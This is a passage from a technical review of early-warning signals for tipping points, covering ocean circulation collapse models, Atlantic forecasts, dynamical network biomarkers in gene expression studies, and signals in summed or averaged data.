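The matrix is most useful when there are a few series, plenty of data and no reliable knowledge of the slow direction. It also helps when the slowest direction is not the one that will fail. In the juvenile–adult–predator model of Boerlijst and colleagues, a slower oscillation hides the falling recovery rate in the failing direction until late. Frequent measurements of all three populations could reveal that decline as a separate eigenvalue long before it became the dominant one. If only the adults are disturbed, even this method stops working near the tipping point, because the data contain almost no movement along the failing direction.

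With many series and a short record, using one well-chosen series is usually better than estimating a full matrix of coefficients. A rough version of the right combination works almost as well as the exact one. In the two-variable example, the plain sum x + y has an autocorrelation of about 0.80, practically the same as the ideal 2x + 3y. A matrix of 400 poorly estimated coefficients can easily do worse. The choice of series still needs some justification, such as a model or an earlier and longer record.

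The amount of data matters even more for early warning than for comparing systems, because the analyst has to repeat the fit in successive windows. Ives and colleagues could distinguish autocorrelations of 0.93 and 0.74 by pooling six summers from three lakes. With a single summer of 16 weekly samples, the standard error of a single-series estimate would be about 0.09 at 0.93 and 0.17 at 0.74. If a lake's recovery slowed enough from one summer to the next to raise its autocorrelation from 0.74 to 0.93, the two estimates would be too uncertain to show the change.

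## Can a better observable be built from data or from knowledge of the transition?

To watch a single series, we need a reason to choose it, and the regressions in the last section can provide one only when there are few variables and plenty of data. Two other approaches have worked in ocean models. Lohmann and colleagues use the edge state, the unstable state on the boundary of the basin of attraction, to predict which variables will start to fluctuate more. Lohmann and Gottwald extract the slow pattern from the data without assuming that the system is linear.

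### Why fluctuations grow towards the edge state

The basin is like a valley, and the edge state is like the lowest pass on the ridge around it. Noise pushes the state around near the bottom, and moves it less far where the slope is steep. When the noise is weak, the probability of reaching a point falls exponentially with its height, so nearly all the rare long excursions follow the easiest climb towards the pass. As the tipping point approaches, the pass gets lower and closer to the bottom of the valley. The ground between them flattens, so fluctuations in that direction grow, while fluctuations in most other directions change little.

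Very close to the tipping point, the direction from the present state to the edge state is the slow direction described in earlier sections. But an analyst with a good model can compute the edge state well before the system gets that close, and compare it with the present state variable by variable. The variables to watch are those in which the two states differ by much more than ordinary fluctuations.

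Lohmann and colleagues tried this on a model that divides the ocean into five boxes and follows their salinities as more fresh water enters the North Atlantic. The edge state and the present state had nearly the same salinity in the Southern Ocean and the Indo-Pacific, and the variance there hardly changed. The two states differed in the northern and tropical Atlantic, where the variance of the salinity rose about tenfold. The variance of a weighted difference of these two salinities, with weights set by the direction from the present state to the edge state, rose almost 20-fold.

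The same reasoning explains why the strength of the circulation, T − S, did poorly in Stommel's two-box model. T and S change by similar amounts along the direction from the present state to the edge state, so the growing fluctuations largely cancel in T − S but show up in T + S.

### Eighty-three variables in an ocean model

A harder test used Veros, a global ocean model with almost a million degrees of freedom. Its coarse grid and fixed atmosphere make it possible to simulate tens of thousands of years. In Veros, the Atlantic overturning circulation collapses when the flow of meltwater into the North Atlantic reaches about 0.36 sverdrups (one sverdrup, Sv, is a million cubic metres per second).

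Ordinary simulations don't stay near an edge state, because the state is unstable. Researchers find it by edge tracking. They take one ocean state that leads to a strong circulation and one that leads to a collapse, average the two, and see which outcome the average leads to. They repeat this until they have two nearly identical states that still lead to opposite outcomes, and then run both forward. Whenever the two drift too far apart, they use the same averaging to bring them closer again. The pair stays close to the boundary and normally settles at the edge state.

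In Veros, the edge state has a colder and fresher deep Atlantic than either the present or the collapsed state, but it lies between them in most other respects. Lohmann and colleagues summarised the model in 83 variables: the temperature, salinity and density of each ocean region at three depths, and the strengths of the main currents. They added random variations to the surface forcing and compared a long simulation at 0.2957 Sv with one at 0.3557 Sv, just short of the collapse.

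The standard deviation at least doubled only in the temperature and salinity of the deep northern and tropical Atlantic, and in the salinity of the northern Atlantic somewhat nearer the surface. Most of the other variables fluctuated only a little more than before. The strength of the overturning circulation fluctuated slightly less, and this decrease was the largest among the 83 variables. Monitoring the circulation's strength would therefore have given no warning that it was about to collapse.

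Another experiment supports the same conclusion. Lohmann and colleagues ran 50 copies of the model and repeatedly discarded those with the strongest circulation and duplicated those with the weakest, to try to push the ensemble into a collapse, but it always recovered. They suspect that the path to a collapse does not begin with a weaker circulation, and in the five-box model it begins with a stronger one.

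Near the tipping point, Veros has several slightly different versions of the strong circulation, and noise may push the model from one to another. This could account for part of the extra variance, but it would not explain why the increase is concentrated in the variables that distinguish the edge state.

### The pattern that decays most slowly

Finding an edge state requires a trustworthy model. Lohmann and Gottwald look for a similar observable in data alone. They start from a property that the weighted sum s = w·x had in the second section: if s starts at some value, its expected value decays at the single rate |λ|. For a nonlinear system, one can ask for a function φ of the state with the same property:

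expected value of φ after time t = exp(λt) φ(starting state)

Many such functions exist, each with its own λ, and those that decay most slowly are the most informative. In a system with two basins, the slowest function is nearly constant within each basin but has a different value in each. Its decay describes rare jumps between the basins, so it is useless as a warning. The next slowest may describe the slowest recovery within the present basin. Close to the tipping point, this function rises steadily from the resting state towards the edge state, and Lohmann and Gottwald propose it as the natural observable.

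They estimate it with diffusion maps, in these steps:

1. Rescale every variable to a variance of 1 and treat each snapshot of the system as a point. Remove a few outliers.
2. Compute the similarity of every pair of points, exp(−d²/ε²), where d is the distance between them and ε sets how quickly similarity fades.
3. Correct for crowded regions, then turn the similarities into the probabilities of a random walk that hops between the points and prefers near ones.
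4. Find the leading eigenvectors of the matrix of hopping probabilities. The first is constant. The next assigns each snapshot a number, the first diffusion coordinate, which changes most slowly as the walk proceeds.
5. Fit this coordinate to physical variables, for instance with a polynomial, to get an observable that can be computed for other periods.

If all the snapshots come from the present basin, the function that describes jumps is practically constant and drops out. The first diffusion coordinate then represents the slowest recovery within the basin.

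### What the method found in Veros

Lohmann and Gottwald applied this to the 83 variables in four simulations of 33,000 years each, saved as five-year averages. The table shows which variables went with the two slowest patterns. (The second column counts from the first simulation to the collapse near 0.36 Sv.)

| Meltwater | Share of the distance covered | Slowest pattern | Next slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
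| 0.2957 Sv | 0% | Density of the deep ocean in several basins | Tropical water below the surface |
| 0.3472 Sv | about 80% | Density of the deep ocean in several basins | Tropical water below the surface |
| 0.3515 Sv | about 87% | Density of the deep ocean in several basins | Salinity and temperature of the deep North Atlantic |
| 0.3557 Sv | about 93% | Salinity and temperature of the deep northern and tropical Atlantic | Density of the deep ocean, mainly in the south |

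In the last simulation, the leading pattern closely resembles the difference between the edge state and the present state. The edge state came from a separate computation without noise, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

They then built several observables from this pattern and compared their variance in the first and last simulations. The variance of the best single variable, the salinity of the deep North Atlantic, rose 12.23-fold. The variance of a linear combination of that salinity and the salinity of the water above it rose 14.21-fold. A cubic polynomial in the deep salinities of the northern and tropical Atlantic did only slightly better than the single variable, with a 12.60-fold rise.

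The best result came from a map of the whole pattern. Lohmann and Gottwald made the map by averaging the snapshots with the highest 5 percent of diffusion coordinate values and subtracting the average of those with the lowest 5 percent. They then projected the deep-ocean data onto the map. The variance of this projection rose 21.05-fold.

It's less clear how much the diffusion map itself contributed. The method ignores the order of the snapshots, so it cannot measure speed directly. Instead, it infers the landscape from where the points lie and treats a direction as slow if the points spread widely along it. For a linear system with normally distributed fluctuations, the first diffusion coordinate is therefore the first principal component of the rescaled data.

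Veros may be close to this case. With 83 variables of variance 1, two snapshots are typically about 13 units apart. Lohmann and Gottwald set ε to 35, which gives snapshots at that distance a similarity of 0.87. The random walk can therefore jump between almost any two snapshots and follows little of the cloud's finer shape. An ordinary principal component analysis would probably have found much the same pattern, but Lohmann and Gottwald left the comparison with older methods to future work.

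### Why the pattern appears late

The relevant pattern became the leading one only in the last tenth or so of the distance. An analyst who trusted the leading pattern at 80 percent of the distance would have tracked the density of the deep ocean. That pattern comes from bursts of cold water in the Southern Ocean, which have little to do with the collapse. The bursts spread through the deep ocean and take centuries to fade.

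Lohmann and Gottwald suggest checking whether fluctuations in the leading pattern have grown compared with earlier data. This would rule out the cold bursts, whose variance does not keep increasing. But it would not identify the right pattern any sooner, and they concede that a reliable warning may come only when random fluctuations already have a substantial chance of tipping the system.

The large increases in variance also depend on hindsight, because the pattern came from the simulation closest to the collapse. Held and Kleinen's degenerate fingerprinting had the same advantage. Finding the pattern also required 33,000 years of data with the meltwater held constant. We have no such record of the real ocean, where meltwater and temperature are changing quickly compared with a pattern that takes centuries to recover. Such a pattern might not show up before the tipping point.

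The edge state avoids part of this problem. In Veros, the edge state at 0.3472 Sv lay in nearly the same direction as the fluctuations at 0.3557 Sv, so researchers could have used it to identify the right variables before they could do so from the data. But they have only sparse measurements of temperature and salinity in the deep Atlantic, and both change so slowly that estimating their variance requires a very long record.

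### Forecasting the time of tipping

Some researchers go further and use slowing down to predict a date. For the fold equation of the first section, k = 2√a and the lag-1 autocorrelation ρ is exp(−kΔt), so

a = (ln ρ / 2Δt)²

One computes the right-hand side in a moving window and fits a straight line to it. If the condition a is falling steadily, the line reaches zero at the tipping point. Lohmann (2025), in *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse*, points out that this method assumes that the observable follows the slow direction, that its autocorrelation gives the recovery rate, and that this rate depends on a as in the fold equation.

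The last assumption can fail even in a system with a single variable. Take dx/dt = x − x³ + m, whose lower resting state disappears when m reaches 0.385. Its recovery rate is k = 3x² − 1, and as m rises, k² falls at a rate of −12x, where x is negative. This rate is 13.9 at m = −0.4 but only 6.9 at the tipping point, so k² does not fall in a straight line. A straight-line forecast made at m = −0.4 would put the tipping point at m = 0.26, too early by about 16 percent of the remaining distance. Lohmann gives a simple model of sea ice in which the curve bends the other way and the forecast comes too late.

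The choice of observable can cause much larger errors. Lohmann and Gottwald simulated a two-variable model in which the edge state lies roughly in the direction of x + y from the resting state. They estimated the autocorrelation from many simulations at once, so scarce data cannot explain the differences:

- The sum x + y gave an accurate date once the system was close enough to the tipping point.
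- The difference x − y gave no forecast at all before noise would have tipped the system.
- With y alone, the line fell gently at first and steepened only near the end, so early data put the tipping point far too late.
- The nonlinear observable from the diffusion map did best, even with data from far away.

The last result again depends on hindsight, because that observable was fitted to data from fairly near the transition. The error with y is more worrying in practice. The points lie almost on a straight line for a long time, so the analyst would see nothing wrong with the fit.

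Lohmann then considers an Atlantic circulation that can fail in parts. His model extends Stommel's to two northern regions where water sinks, one for the Labrador and Irminger seas and one for the Nordic seas. Sinking shuts down either in one region first or in both together, depending on how the atmosphere cools and freshens them.

When both regions fail together, the flow into the second region gives no useful warning of its own collapse. The total flow slows down, but forecasts based on it put the collapse much too late until it happens. When one region has already failed, some observables become less variable all the way to the second tipping point, so extrapolating them gives a trend with the wrong sign. The sum of temperature and salinity in the failing region is the most reliable observable in each case, though its early forecasts are also biased. An analyst can't tell from any of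 these signals whether the coming collapse will be partial or complete.

### Claims about the real Atlantic

Direct measurements of the Atlantic overturning circulation cover only about two decades, so claims about its stability rest on indirect indices. The best-known forecast, *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023), used the surface temperature of the North Atlantic south of Greenland, minus twice the global average to correct for warming. The preprint put the collapse at 2069, with a 95 percent interval from 2034 to 2128. *Machine-learning prediction of tipping with applications to the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (Panahi, Kong and colleagues, 2024) gave a window from 2040 to 2065 for the collapse.

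The interval around 2069 is too narrow. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen obtained it by simulating their fitted model 1,000 times and repeating the estimate, which measures the uncertainty only if the index follows the fold equation. The interval also does not include the uncertainty about whether they chose the right index, which Lohmann argues may have no upper limit unless there are grounds for excluding some observables.

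*Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (Emirzade, Ajagun-Brauns and colleagues, 2026) tested three common temperature indices in five climate models, where the true circulation is known. The indices correlated weakly with the strength of the overturning and did not reproduce changes in its recovery rate. They also contained signals from the subpolar gyre, a horizontal circulation south of Greenland that might tip on its own.

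Emirzade and colleagues then used ridge regression to build the best linear index they could from surface temperature and salinity, separately for each model. In simulations of the period since 1850, these indices had correlations of 0.68 to 0.89 with the true strength of the circulation. Their recovery rates matched those of the circulation much less closely, so an index can evidently track a quantity well and still be a poor guide to its stability. In CanESM5, for example, the correlation between the index and the circulation was 0.89 for strength but only 0.18 for recovery rate.

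Emirzade and colleagues also applied versions of their indices trained on temperature alone to real observations since the late nineteenth century. The traditional indices show the circulation weakening, but four of the five new ones show it strengthening, and the fifth shows a decline too small to be significant. Four of the five still show slower recovery, but with 30-year smoothing none of the changes is significant. The researchers caution that they did not design these indices for use outside the model each was trained on. Their results do not rule out a loss of stability.

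Even a perfect index of circulation strength might give no warning, since the strength itself gives none in the Veros model. The most useful variable also differs between models. Lohmann's review includes one model in which the best signal is in the salinity of the deep Atlantic at its southern border, and another in which variance and autocorrelation rise at different latitudes. The forecasts that give dates therefore deserve little weight, and the lack of a clear signal in some indices is not reassuring either.

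More realistic edge states may eventually narrow the choice of observable. *Critical ocean physics on the edge of AMOC instability* (Börner, von der Heydt and colleagues, 2026) computes one in the ocean component of a full climate model, with a grid of about one degree. As in Veros, the edge state is colder than both the strong and the collapsed state, at least in the northern North Atlantic. But its freshwater content there lies between theirs, whereas in Veros the deep Atlantic was fresher in the edge state than in either of the others. The two studies cover different depths and regions, so they may not conflict, but a list of variables to monitor that comes from one model can't simply be applied to the real ocean.

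Börner and colleagues use the edge state to look for a physical sign of collapse rather than a statistical one. Two of their starting states had circulations of 7.6 and 7.2 Sv. Both fell below 4 Sv within five years, yet one eventually recovered and the other collapsed, so circulation strength alone was hardly enough to distinguish them. The net effect of surface heat and freshwater exchange on the density of the northern waters was a better guide. Recovery went with denser surface water and collapse with lighter water, while at the edge state the effects of heat and freshwater nearly cancelled.

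This indicator needs no estimate of variance or autocorrelation, and it may work even when conditions change too fast for slowing down to appear. However, it would detect a collapse only after the collapse had begun. Börner and colleagues also tested it with the atmosphere and sea ice held to a fixed climate.

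## What do dynamical network biomarkers measure, and how well do they work?

Most of the methods so far need long records, which are rare in medicine. A microarray, a chip that measures how active each gene is in a tissue sample, gives over 20,000 readings at once, but taking the sample may mean killing the animal. A typical study has thousands of variables, a handful of subjects at each stage of a disease, and no time series. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2012) proposed a method for such data in *Detecting early-warning signals for sudden deterioration of complex diseases*. They look for a small group of genes that, near a transition, vary more between subjects and correlate more strongly with one another but less strongly with all the other genes. They call this group a dynamical network biomarker.

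### Three criteria from one slow direction

These criteria follow from the variance formula in the second section if the slow direction involves only some of the genes. Let vᵢ be the loading of gene i, and let S be the variance of the slow fluctuations, which grows as 1/|λ|. Near the tipping point,

covariance of genes i and j ≈ vᵢvⱼS + a bounded remainder

A gene's variance is its covariance with itself, so it grows with S if the gene has a nonzero loading. If two genes both have nonzero loadings, the term containing S dominates their covariance and both variances as S grows, so their correlation tends to +1 or −1. If only one of them has a nonzero loading, its variance grows while their covariance stays bounded, so their correlation tends to zero.

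Chen, Liu and colleagues combine the three criteria in a composite index:

index = (mean standard deviation in the group × mean absolute correlation within the group) / (mean absolute correlation between the group and the other genes)

In this example, a group of three genes has equal loadings, scaled so that the slow fluctuations add S to the variance of each gene. Each also has independent fast fluctuations with a variance of 1. A gene outside the group has fast fluctuations with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.3 with those of each group member. The last two columns show the results when the outside gene also has a loading, a tenth as large as the others.

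| S | Standard deviation in the group | Correlation within the group | Correlation with outsider, no loading | Index | Correlation with outsider, small loading | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 3.3 | 0.28 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 3.2 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 30 | 0.36 | 7.8 |
| 99 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 330 | 0.72 | 14 |

When the outsider has no loading, the index is S/0.3, so it rises in inverse proportion to the recovery rate. With a small loading, the outside correlation rises instead of falling, and most of the increase in the index disappears. The index can also jump spuriously. If the covariance of the fast fluctuations were −0.3, it would exactly cancel the slow part at S = 3, making the index infinite.

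Koizumi, Oku and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying pre-disease signals before metabolic syndrome in mice by dynamical network biomarkers*, left the outside correlation out of their scores because in theory it works only if some loadings are exactly zero, which is unlikely in a living organism. In their data, this correlation hardly changed.

### Subjects instead of a time series

If many subjects are equally far from the tipping point and fluctuate independently around the same average, the variance across subjects at one moment equals the variance that one subject would show over a long time. The same is true of correlations between variables. Autocorrelation requires repeated measurements of the same individual, so these studies usually don't measure it.

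Correlations estimated from few subjects are very imprecise. Two unrelated genes have an average absolute correlation of 0.50 in samples of four subjects and 0.42 in samples of five, and Koizumi and colleagues subtract these values from their scores. With six subjects the average is 0.375, so the true outside correlations of 0.21 and 0.09 in the first two rows of the table would both be measured as about 0.4, and the predicted fall would be very hard to detect.

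Mixing subjects at different stages of a disease is a more serious problem, because the mixing alone creates correlation. Suppose that nothing slows down, but half the subjects have already moved to a new state in which every gene in the group is six units higher. The difference between the two halves adds 9 to the variance of each gene and to the covariance of each pair. The group then has a standard deviation of 3.2, an internal correlation of 0.90 and an outside correlation of 0.09, as in the second row of the table.

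The index would rise as subjects began to cross, peak when half had crossed, and fall once all had. An analyst might mistake the peak for a warning of a change that was already under way. Permanent differences between individuals also inflate the variance, as Koizumi and colleagues acknowledge, but they alone would not produce a peak at one stage.

### Finding the group among thousands of genes

There are too many possible groups of genes to test them all, so the original approach sorts genes into clusters that vary together, computes the composite index for each cluster at each stage, and picks the cluster and stage with the highest value. Vafaee (2016), in *Using Multi-objective Optimization to Identify Dynamical Network Biomarkers as Early-warning Signals*, treats the search as an optimisation with several objectives. This makes sense because the group with the largest fluctuations may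 not have the strongest internal correlation.

Chen, Liu and colleagues applied their method to existing data on acute lung injury in mice. One group had inhaled phosgene, a poisonous gas, and a control group had breathed air, with about six mice per group at each of several times over three days. The signal peaked at 8 hours. *Identifying critical state of complex diseases by single-sample Kullback–Leibler divergence* later also found a peak at 8 hours, using a different statistic that compares whole distributions of gene activity. That peak stayed at 8 hours in all six reduced datasets made by leaving out samples.

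The timing therefore doesn't seem to depend on one odd mouse or one formula. But the evidence comes from one exposure experiment, and applying a second statistic to it is not an independent test. Many genes respond to the poison at that stage, and if some mice respond sooner than others, the signal could come from the mixture of stages described above.

### Mice before metabolic syndrome

Koizumi and colleagues studied a slower disease. They used a strain of mice that develops obesity, high blood sugar and related disorders at about 8 to 12 weeks of age, and a related strain that does not. They measured gene activity in fat tissue with 64 microarrays, using about five mice of each strain at each age from three to seven weeks. They then selected genes in three steps, here for the five-week-old mice:

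1. Keep the 10 percent of genes whose standard deviation is largest relative to the control strain.
2. Among these, keep the half whose correlations with one another have increased most.
3. Remove those whose correlations with the remaining genes have also increased strongly, which leaves only the fifth of the first set with the smallest increases as candidates.

This left 147 of about 24,000 genes. Their average standard deviation and their average correlation with one another both peaked sharply at five weeks, at least three weeks before the usual onset of the disease. Body weight and blood sugar had not yet reached the thresholds for obesity and prediabetes. Koizumi and colleagues concluded that the fat tissue went through a critical transition between five and six weeks, and that this transition later caused changes elsewhere in the body.

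However, they chose these genes for having large fluctuations and strong correlations at five weeks. They also tried many cut-offs for the three steps and looked for a gene set with a sharp peak in both scores. This procedure would produce a peak even if the two strains did not differ. Suppose they did not, all genes had the same normally distributed variability, and each group had five mice. A tenth of the genes would, by chance, have standard deviations at least twice those of the controls. These genes' average standard deviation would be about 36 percent higher at the chosen age than at any other, even before anyone searched for the best cut-offs.

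Koizumi and colleagues repeated the selection with one mouse left out each time, and on average recovered about 75 of the 147 genes. They also repeated it with three-week-old mice of the obese strain in place of the control strain. This gave 209 genes, of which 30 were in the original group, when chance alone would give about one. But both selections used the same five-week-old obese mice, so any peculiarity of those few animals would affect both.

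They also estimated the recovery rate from the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the 147 genes, and found that the rate was lowest at five weeks. This adds little, because the genes were chosen for their large and correlated fluctuations at five weeks, so the eigenvalue was bound to be large then.

The genes' functions are another reason for doubt. Most of the biological functions over-represented in the group concern reproduction, such as sperm formation. Koizumi and colleagues suggest that existing databases of gene function may not suit a group found in such a new way. Contamination is another possible explanation, because the fat came from around the epididymis, the duct that stores sperm. Traces of reproductive tissue in one or two samples would raise the measured expression of many of these genes together. The genes would then vary a lot and correlate strongly with one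 another but only weakly with the rest. This is conjecture, but the three criteria alone could not rule it out.

A later paper, *Suppression of Dynamical Network Biomarker Signals at the Predisease State*, measured the same 147 genes in mice of the obese strain that received a traditional Japanese medicine from three weeks of age. At five weeks, 134 of the genes had a smaller standard deviation than in untreated mice, and in 80 of them it was less than half as large. This is good evidence only if the untreated mice were not the ones used to choose the genes, because genes chosen for unusually large variation in one set of animals will vary less in almost any other set, treated or not.

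*Integration of Dynamical Network Biomarkers, Control Theory and Drosophila Model* (2025) applied the approach to fruit flies and identified Vasa/DDX4 as a potential target for treating metabolic syndrome. DDX4 is one of the 147 genes and is better known for its role in the cells that form eggs and sperm. An effect on metabolism in flies would make contamination a less plausible explanation for the gene's presence in the group, but it would not show that fluctuations in its expression give a warning.

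Even if the signal is real, it would be hard to use in people. It lasted for only one of the weekly measurements, so detecting a similar signal would require weekly tests of gene activity, which Koizumi and colleagues consider impractical. They also want measurements between four and five weeks, because a gradual rise would point to a loss of stability and not just a temporary increase in noise.

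### The single-sample version

A doctor usually has data from one patient rather than from a group at the same stage. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying critical states of complex diseases using single-sample dynamic network biomarkers*, adapted the index to a single patient by using a group of healthy people as a reference. They replaced the standard deviation with the patient's deviation from the reference average, and each correlation with the change in that correlation when the patient is added to the reference group.

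Suppose two genes are uncorrelated in 20 healthy people. Adding a patient three standard deviations above average in both genes raises their correlation from 0 to 0.31. A patient one standard deviation above average in both raises it to only 0.05. Both parts of the new index therefore depend on how far the patient is from the healthy average.

*Hallmarks of the pre-disease state* (2026) argues that predicting disease requires "fluctuation studies" instead of the usual comparisons of concentrations. But a single measurement can't show whether a patient's gene expression is fluctuating around the healthy average or has settled at a new one. A high index value may be useful for diagnosis, but it isn't evidence of slow recovery without further measurements.

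In *Detecting Early Warning Signal of Influenza A Disease*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2018) applied another sample-specific index to gene activity during influenza. They selected 144 genes and identified the seventh measurement period as the pre-disease state. Here too, the genes and the period came from the same dataset, so the result needs to be tested on other infections.

### Cells that choose a fate

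Cell biology allows a better test because an experimenter can measure hundreds of nearly identical systems. In *Cell Fate Decision as High-Dimensional Critical State Transition*, Mojtahedi, Skupin and colleagues (2016) studied mouse blood progenitor cells, which can become either red blood cells or myeloid cells (which include several kinds of white blood cell). They treated the cells with a signal for one fate, a signal for the other, or both, and measured 17 genes in a total of 1,600 individual cells before treatment and on days one, three and six. They had chosen the genes beforehand for their known role in this decision, which avoids the main problem with the mouse study above.

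Their index divides the average absolute correlation between genes by the average correlation between cells. The correlation between two cells measures how similar their patterns of activity are across the 17 genes. It should fall as the fluctuations grow, so it replaces the standard deviation used in the composite index. With either signal alone, the correlation between genes nearly doubled by day three and the correlation between cells fell. The index more than doubled, then dropped by day six, when the cells had formed two distinct clusters.

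The population also began to split around day three, so a mixture of cell types could have caused the peak. Mojtahedi and colleagues tried to rule this out by sorting the cells by a surface protein, Sca1, and analysing the fractions separately. Sorting by Sca1 alone could not fully rule this out, because they found that some cells with unchanged Sca1 had already begun moving towards the opposite fate from the one intended. In a second experiment they used an additional surface protein to separate three subpopulations, and the index was much higher in each than in untreated cells. This makes a simple mixture less likely, though cells within a subpopulation could still have been at different stages.

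Mojtahedi and colleagues also measured recovery directly, which the studies of diseased tissue could not do. They isolated the cells with the lowest Sca1 and timed how long they took to restore the original range of Sca1 values. Untreated cells took five to six days, while cells that had received the myeloid signal for one day took at least nine. Critical slowing down would explain the difference, but so might the treatment itself, since Sca1 normally falls as cells commit to a fate. They acknowledge that the delay could have many causes.

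They then applied the index to published data on developing lung cells. It rose as the cells approached commitment to a fate, even when it was calculated from random sets of 20, 200 or 2,000 genes. This is useful to an analyst who doesn't know which genes to measure, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea of a small dominant group, because a random set of 20 genes would contain few members of such a group. Either the slow direction involves a large share of all genes, or the index was responding to a broader change in the cell population.

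*Zebrafish neuromesodermal progenitors undergo a critical state transition in vivo* tested the index, which other researchers had defined, in another animal. The index was highest in cells that can still become either spinal cord or muscle-forming tissue, and lower in cells further along either path. This agrees with the blood-cell result. But the study compared cell types, so it shows only that uncommitted cells are more variable. It doesn't show that the index rises before they commit.

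### Does a better way of choosing the group help?

*Early-warning signals using dynamical network markers selected by covariance* (Matsumori, Sakai and Aihara, 2019) defines the group as the variables with large entries in the slow direction and derives an indicator from the sample covariance matrix. In simulated networks of harvested populations, this indicator was consistently better than a conventional one, whatever the network's structure.

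The worked example shows why covariance is a sensible choice. The covariance between any two group members is S, so it rises from 1 to 9 to 99 even if the outsider has a small loading, and calculating it doesn't require dividing by a nearly zero correlation. However, *Using covariance of node states to design early warning signals* found that covariance isn't always better than variance alone.

Selection by covariance avoids the problem of exactly zero loadings, but not the problem of small samples. Five mice can differ in at most four independent directions, however many genes a microarray measures, so many groups of genes will appear to move together by chance, whether measured by covariance or correlation. Mixing subjects at different stages also affects covariances and correlations in the same way.

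Researchers in the field have raised related concerns. Peng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *DNFE* that most traditional methods that ignore the direction of influence between genes are not robust when there are many variables and few samples. Luonan Chen, the first author of the 2012 paper, co-wrote *DNFE*. Bian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Utilizing Causal Network Markers to Identify Tipping Points ahead of Critical Transition*, also criticise dynamical network biomarkers for ignoring direction and for their limited robustness to noise. Both groups propose using directed networks instead. *Detection of critical transition states in complex diseases* (2026) replaces the usual correlation with one that can also capture nonlinear relationships.

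Such changes may well improve the statistic, but it can still show a false peak if the genes are chosen and tested on the same subjects. A convincing test would fix the genes, the formula and the threshold on one group of animals, then apply them to new animals sampled often enough to show a rise before the transition. It would also include animals that never become ill. If a second group isn't feasible, a partial substitute is to shuffle the stages among the subjects and repeat the entire search, including the choice of cut-offs, to see how high a peak chance can produce.

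## What is lost when components are summed or averaged?

A microarray reading is already a total because it adds up a gene's activity across the many cells in a tissue sample. A country's measles cases and a region's plant cover are also totals, and often nobody records the parts separately. Whether a total carries a warning depends on how many parts lose stability and whether those parts move together.

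### A hundred units, a few of them failing

This example has 100 units, each starting with a variance of 1 and a recovery rate of 1. The recovery rate of a few units then falls to 0.1, which raises their variance tenfold. The others don't change, and all units are independent except where noted in the table. The lag-1 autocorrelation of the total starts at 0.37 in every row.

| Units that lose recovery | Variance of the total before | After | Rise | Autocorrelation of the total after |
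|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 109 | 9% | 0.42 |
| Five, independent | 100 | 145 | 45% | 0.55 |
| Five that fluctuate together | 120 | 345 | 188% | 0.76 |
| Four, two of which rise whenever the other two fall | 96 | 96 | 0% | 0.37 |

To be fairly sure of detecting a 9 percent rise in the total's variance, an analyst would need roughly 2,000 independent measurements before the change and as many after it. If the analyst measured the failing unit itself, about a dozen before and a dozen after would be enough. Using the average instead of the total doesn't change these requirements, because it divides every variance by the same number.

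The total gives every unit the same weight, so its loading is the sum of the slow direction's entries. Five equal entries make the loading five times as large as one entry would, and the signal, which depends on the square of the loading, 25 times as large. Entries with opposite signs cancel. A total therefore works when the slow direction has the same sign across many units, but fails when that direction is local or consists of opposing parts.

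In a large system, a small share of failing units can noticeably raise the variance of the total if they fluctuate together. Their contribution to the variance grows with the square of their number, while the background grows only in proportion to the size of the system. Three such units in 100 raise the variance by more than half, and so do 25 in 10,000.

The signs of the entries in the slow direction depend on how the units affect one another. If an increase in one unit never reduces another, then by the Perron–Frobenius theorem no two entries have opposite signs. Species that help each other meet this condition, but competitors don't. In the chain of four competing species that Ghadami and colleagues simulated, the two largest entries, those of species 2 and 3, have opposite signs and largely cancel when the populations are summed. The signal in the total population is therefore about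 a tenth of the signal in species 2, and the total also contains the noise of all four species.

### When the total is clearer than any part

Now suppose that one slow fluctuation weakly affects all 100 units, with a loading of 0.1 each, and that each unit also has independent noise with a variance of 1. If the variance of the slow fluctuation rises from 1 to 10, the variance of a single unit rises only from 1.01 to 1.10, which is hard to detect. The variance of the total rises from 200 to 1,100, because the shared fluctuation adds up across units while the independent noise partly cancels.

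This advantage depends on the noise being independent. If something harmless, such as the weather, gave the 95 healthy units in the table's third row a pairwise correlation of only 0.1, the rise in the total would be 22 percent instead of 188 percent.

Bathiany, Claussen and Fraedrich (2013), in *Detecting hotspots of atmosphere–vegetation interaction via slowing down*, found that the warning signal can weaken in individual parts of a simple model of North African vegetation. In the model, plants increase the rain that supports them, and the plant cover collapses when background rainfall falls too low. The researchers divided the region into 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 identical cells and spread the feedback evenly over them. The region collapsed at the same point each time, but autocorrelation and variance at any single cell rose less as the number of cells grew.

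Because the cells are identical, the slow direction is their unweighted average. With 20 cells, if the region's recovery rate falls from 0.1 to 0.02 per year, the variance of the average rises nearly fivefold, while the variance of a single cell rises by about a third. As an exception, the variance of single cells still rose when the noise acted through rainfall, but partly because plants respond more strongly to rainfall in drier conditions, which would happen even without feedback.

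### Slowing down in total case counts

Totals have also worked in much more complicated simulations. Brett, Ajelli and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting critical slowing down in high-dimensional epidemiological systems*, simulated the return of a measles-like disease in five models. The simplest treats a population of one million as evenly mixed, while the most detailed follow individuals through households and schools. In each model, the share of newborns vaccinated fell from 92 to 70 percent over 15 years. Large outbreaks become possible at the threshold where R, the average number of people that one case infects, reaches 1.

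The autocorrelation of the total number of cases rose before the threshold in all five models. Brett and colleagues scored each indicator by the probability that its value one year before the threshold exceeded a value from the period before vaccination declined, so a useless indicator would score 0.5. The mean and variance scored 0.75 to 0.83, and the autocorrelation and variance-to-mean ratio scored 0.67 to 0.81. Skewness, kurtosis and the coefficient of variation rose in some models and fell in others.

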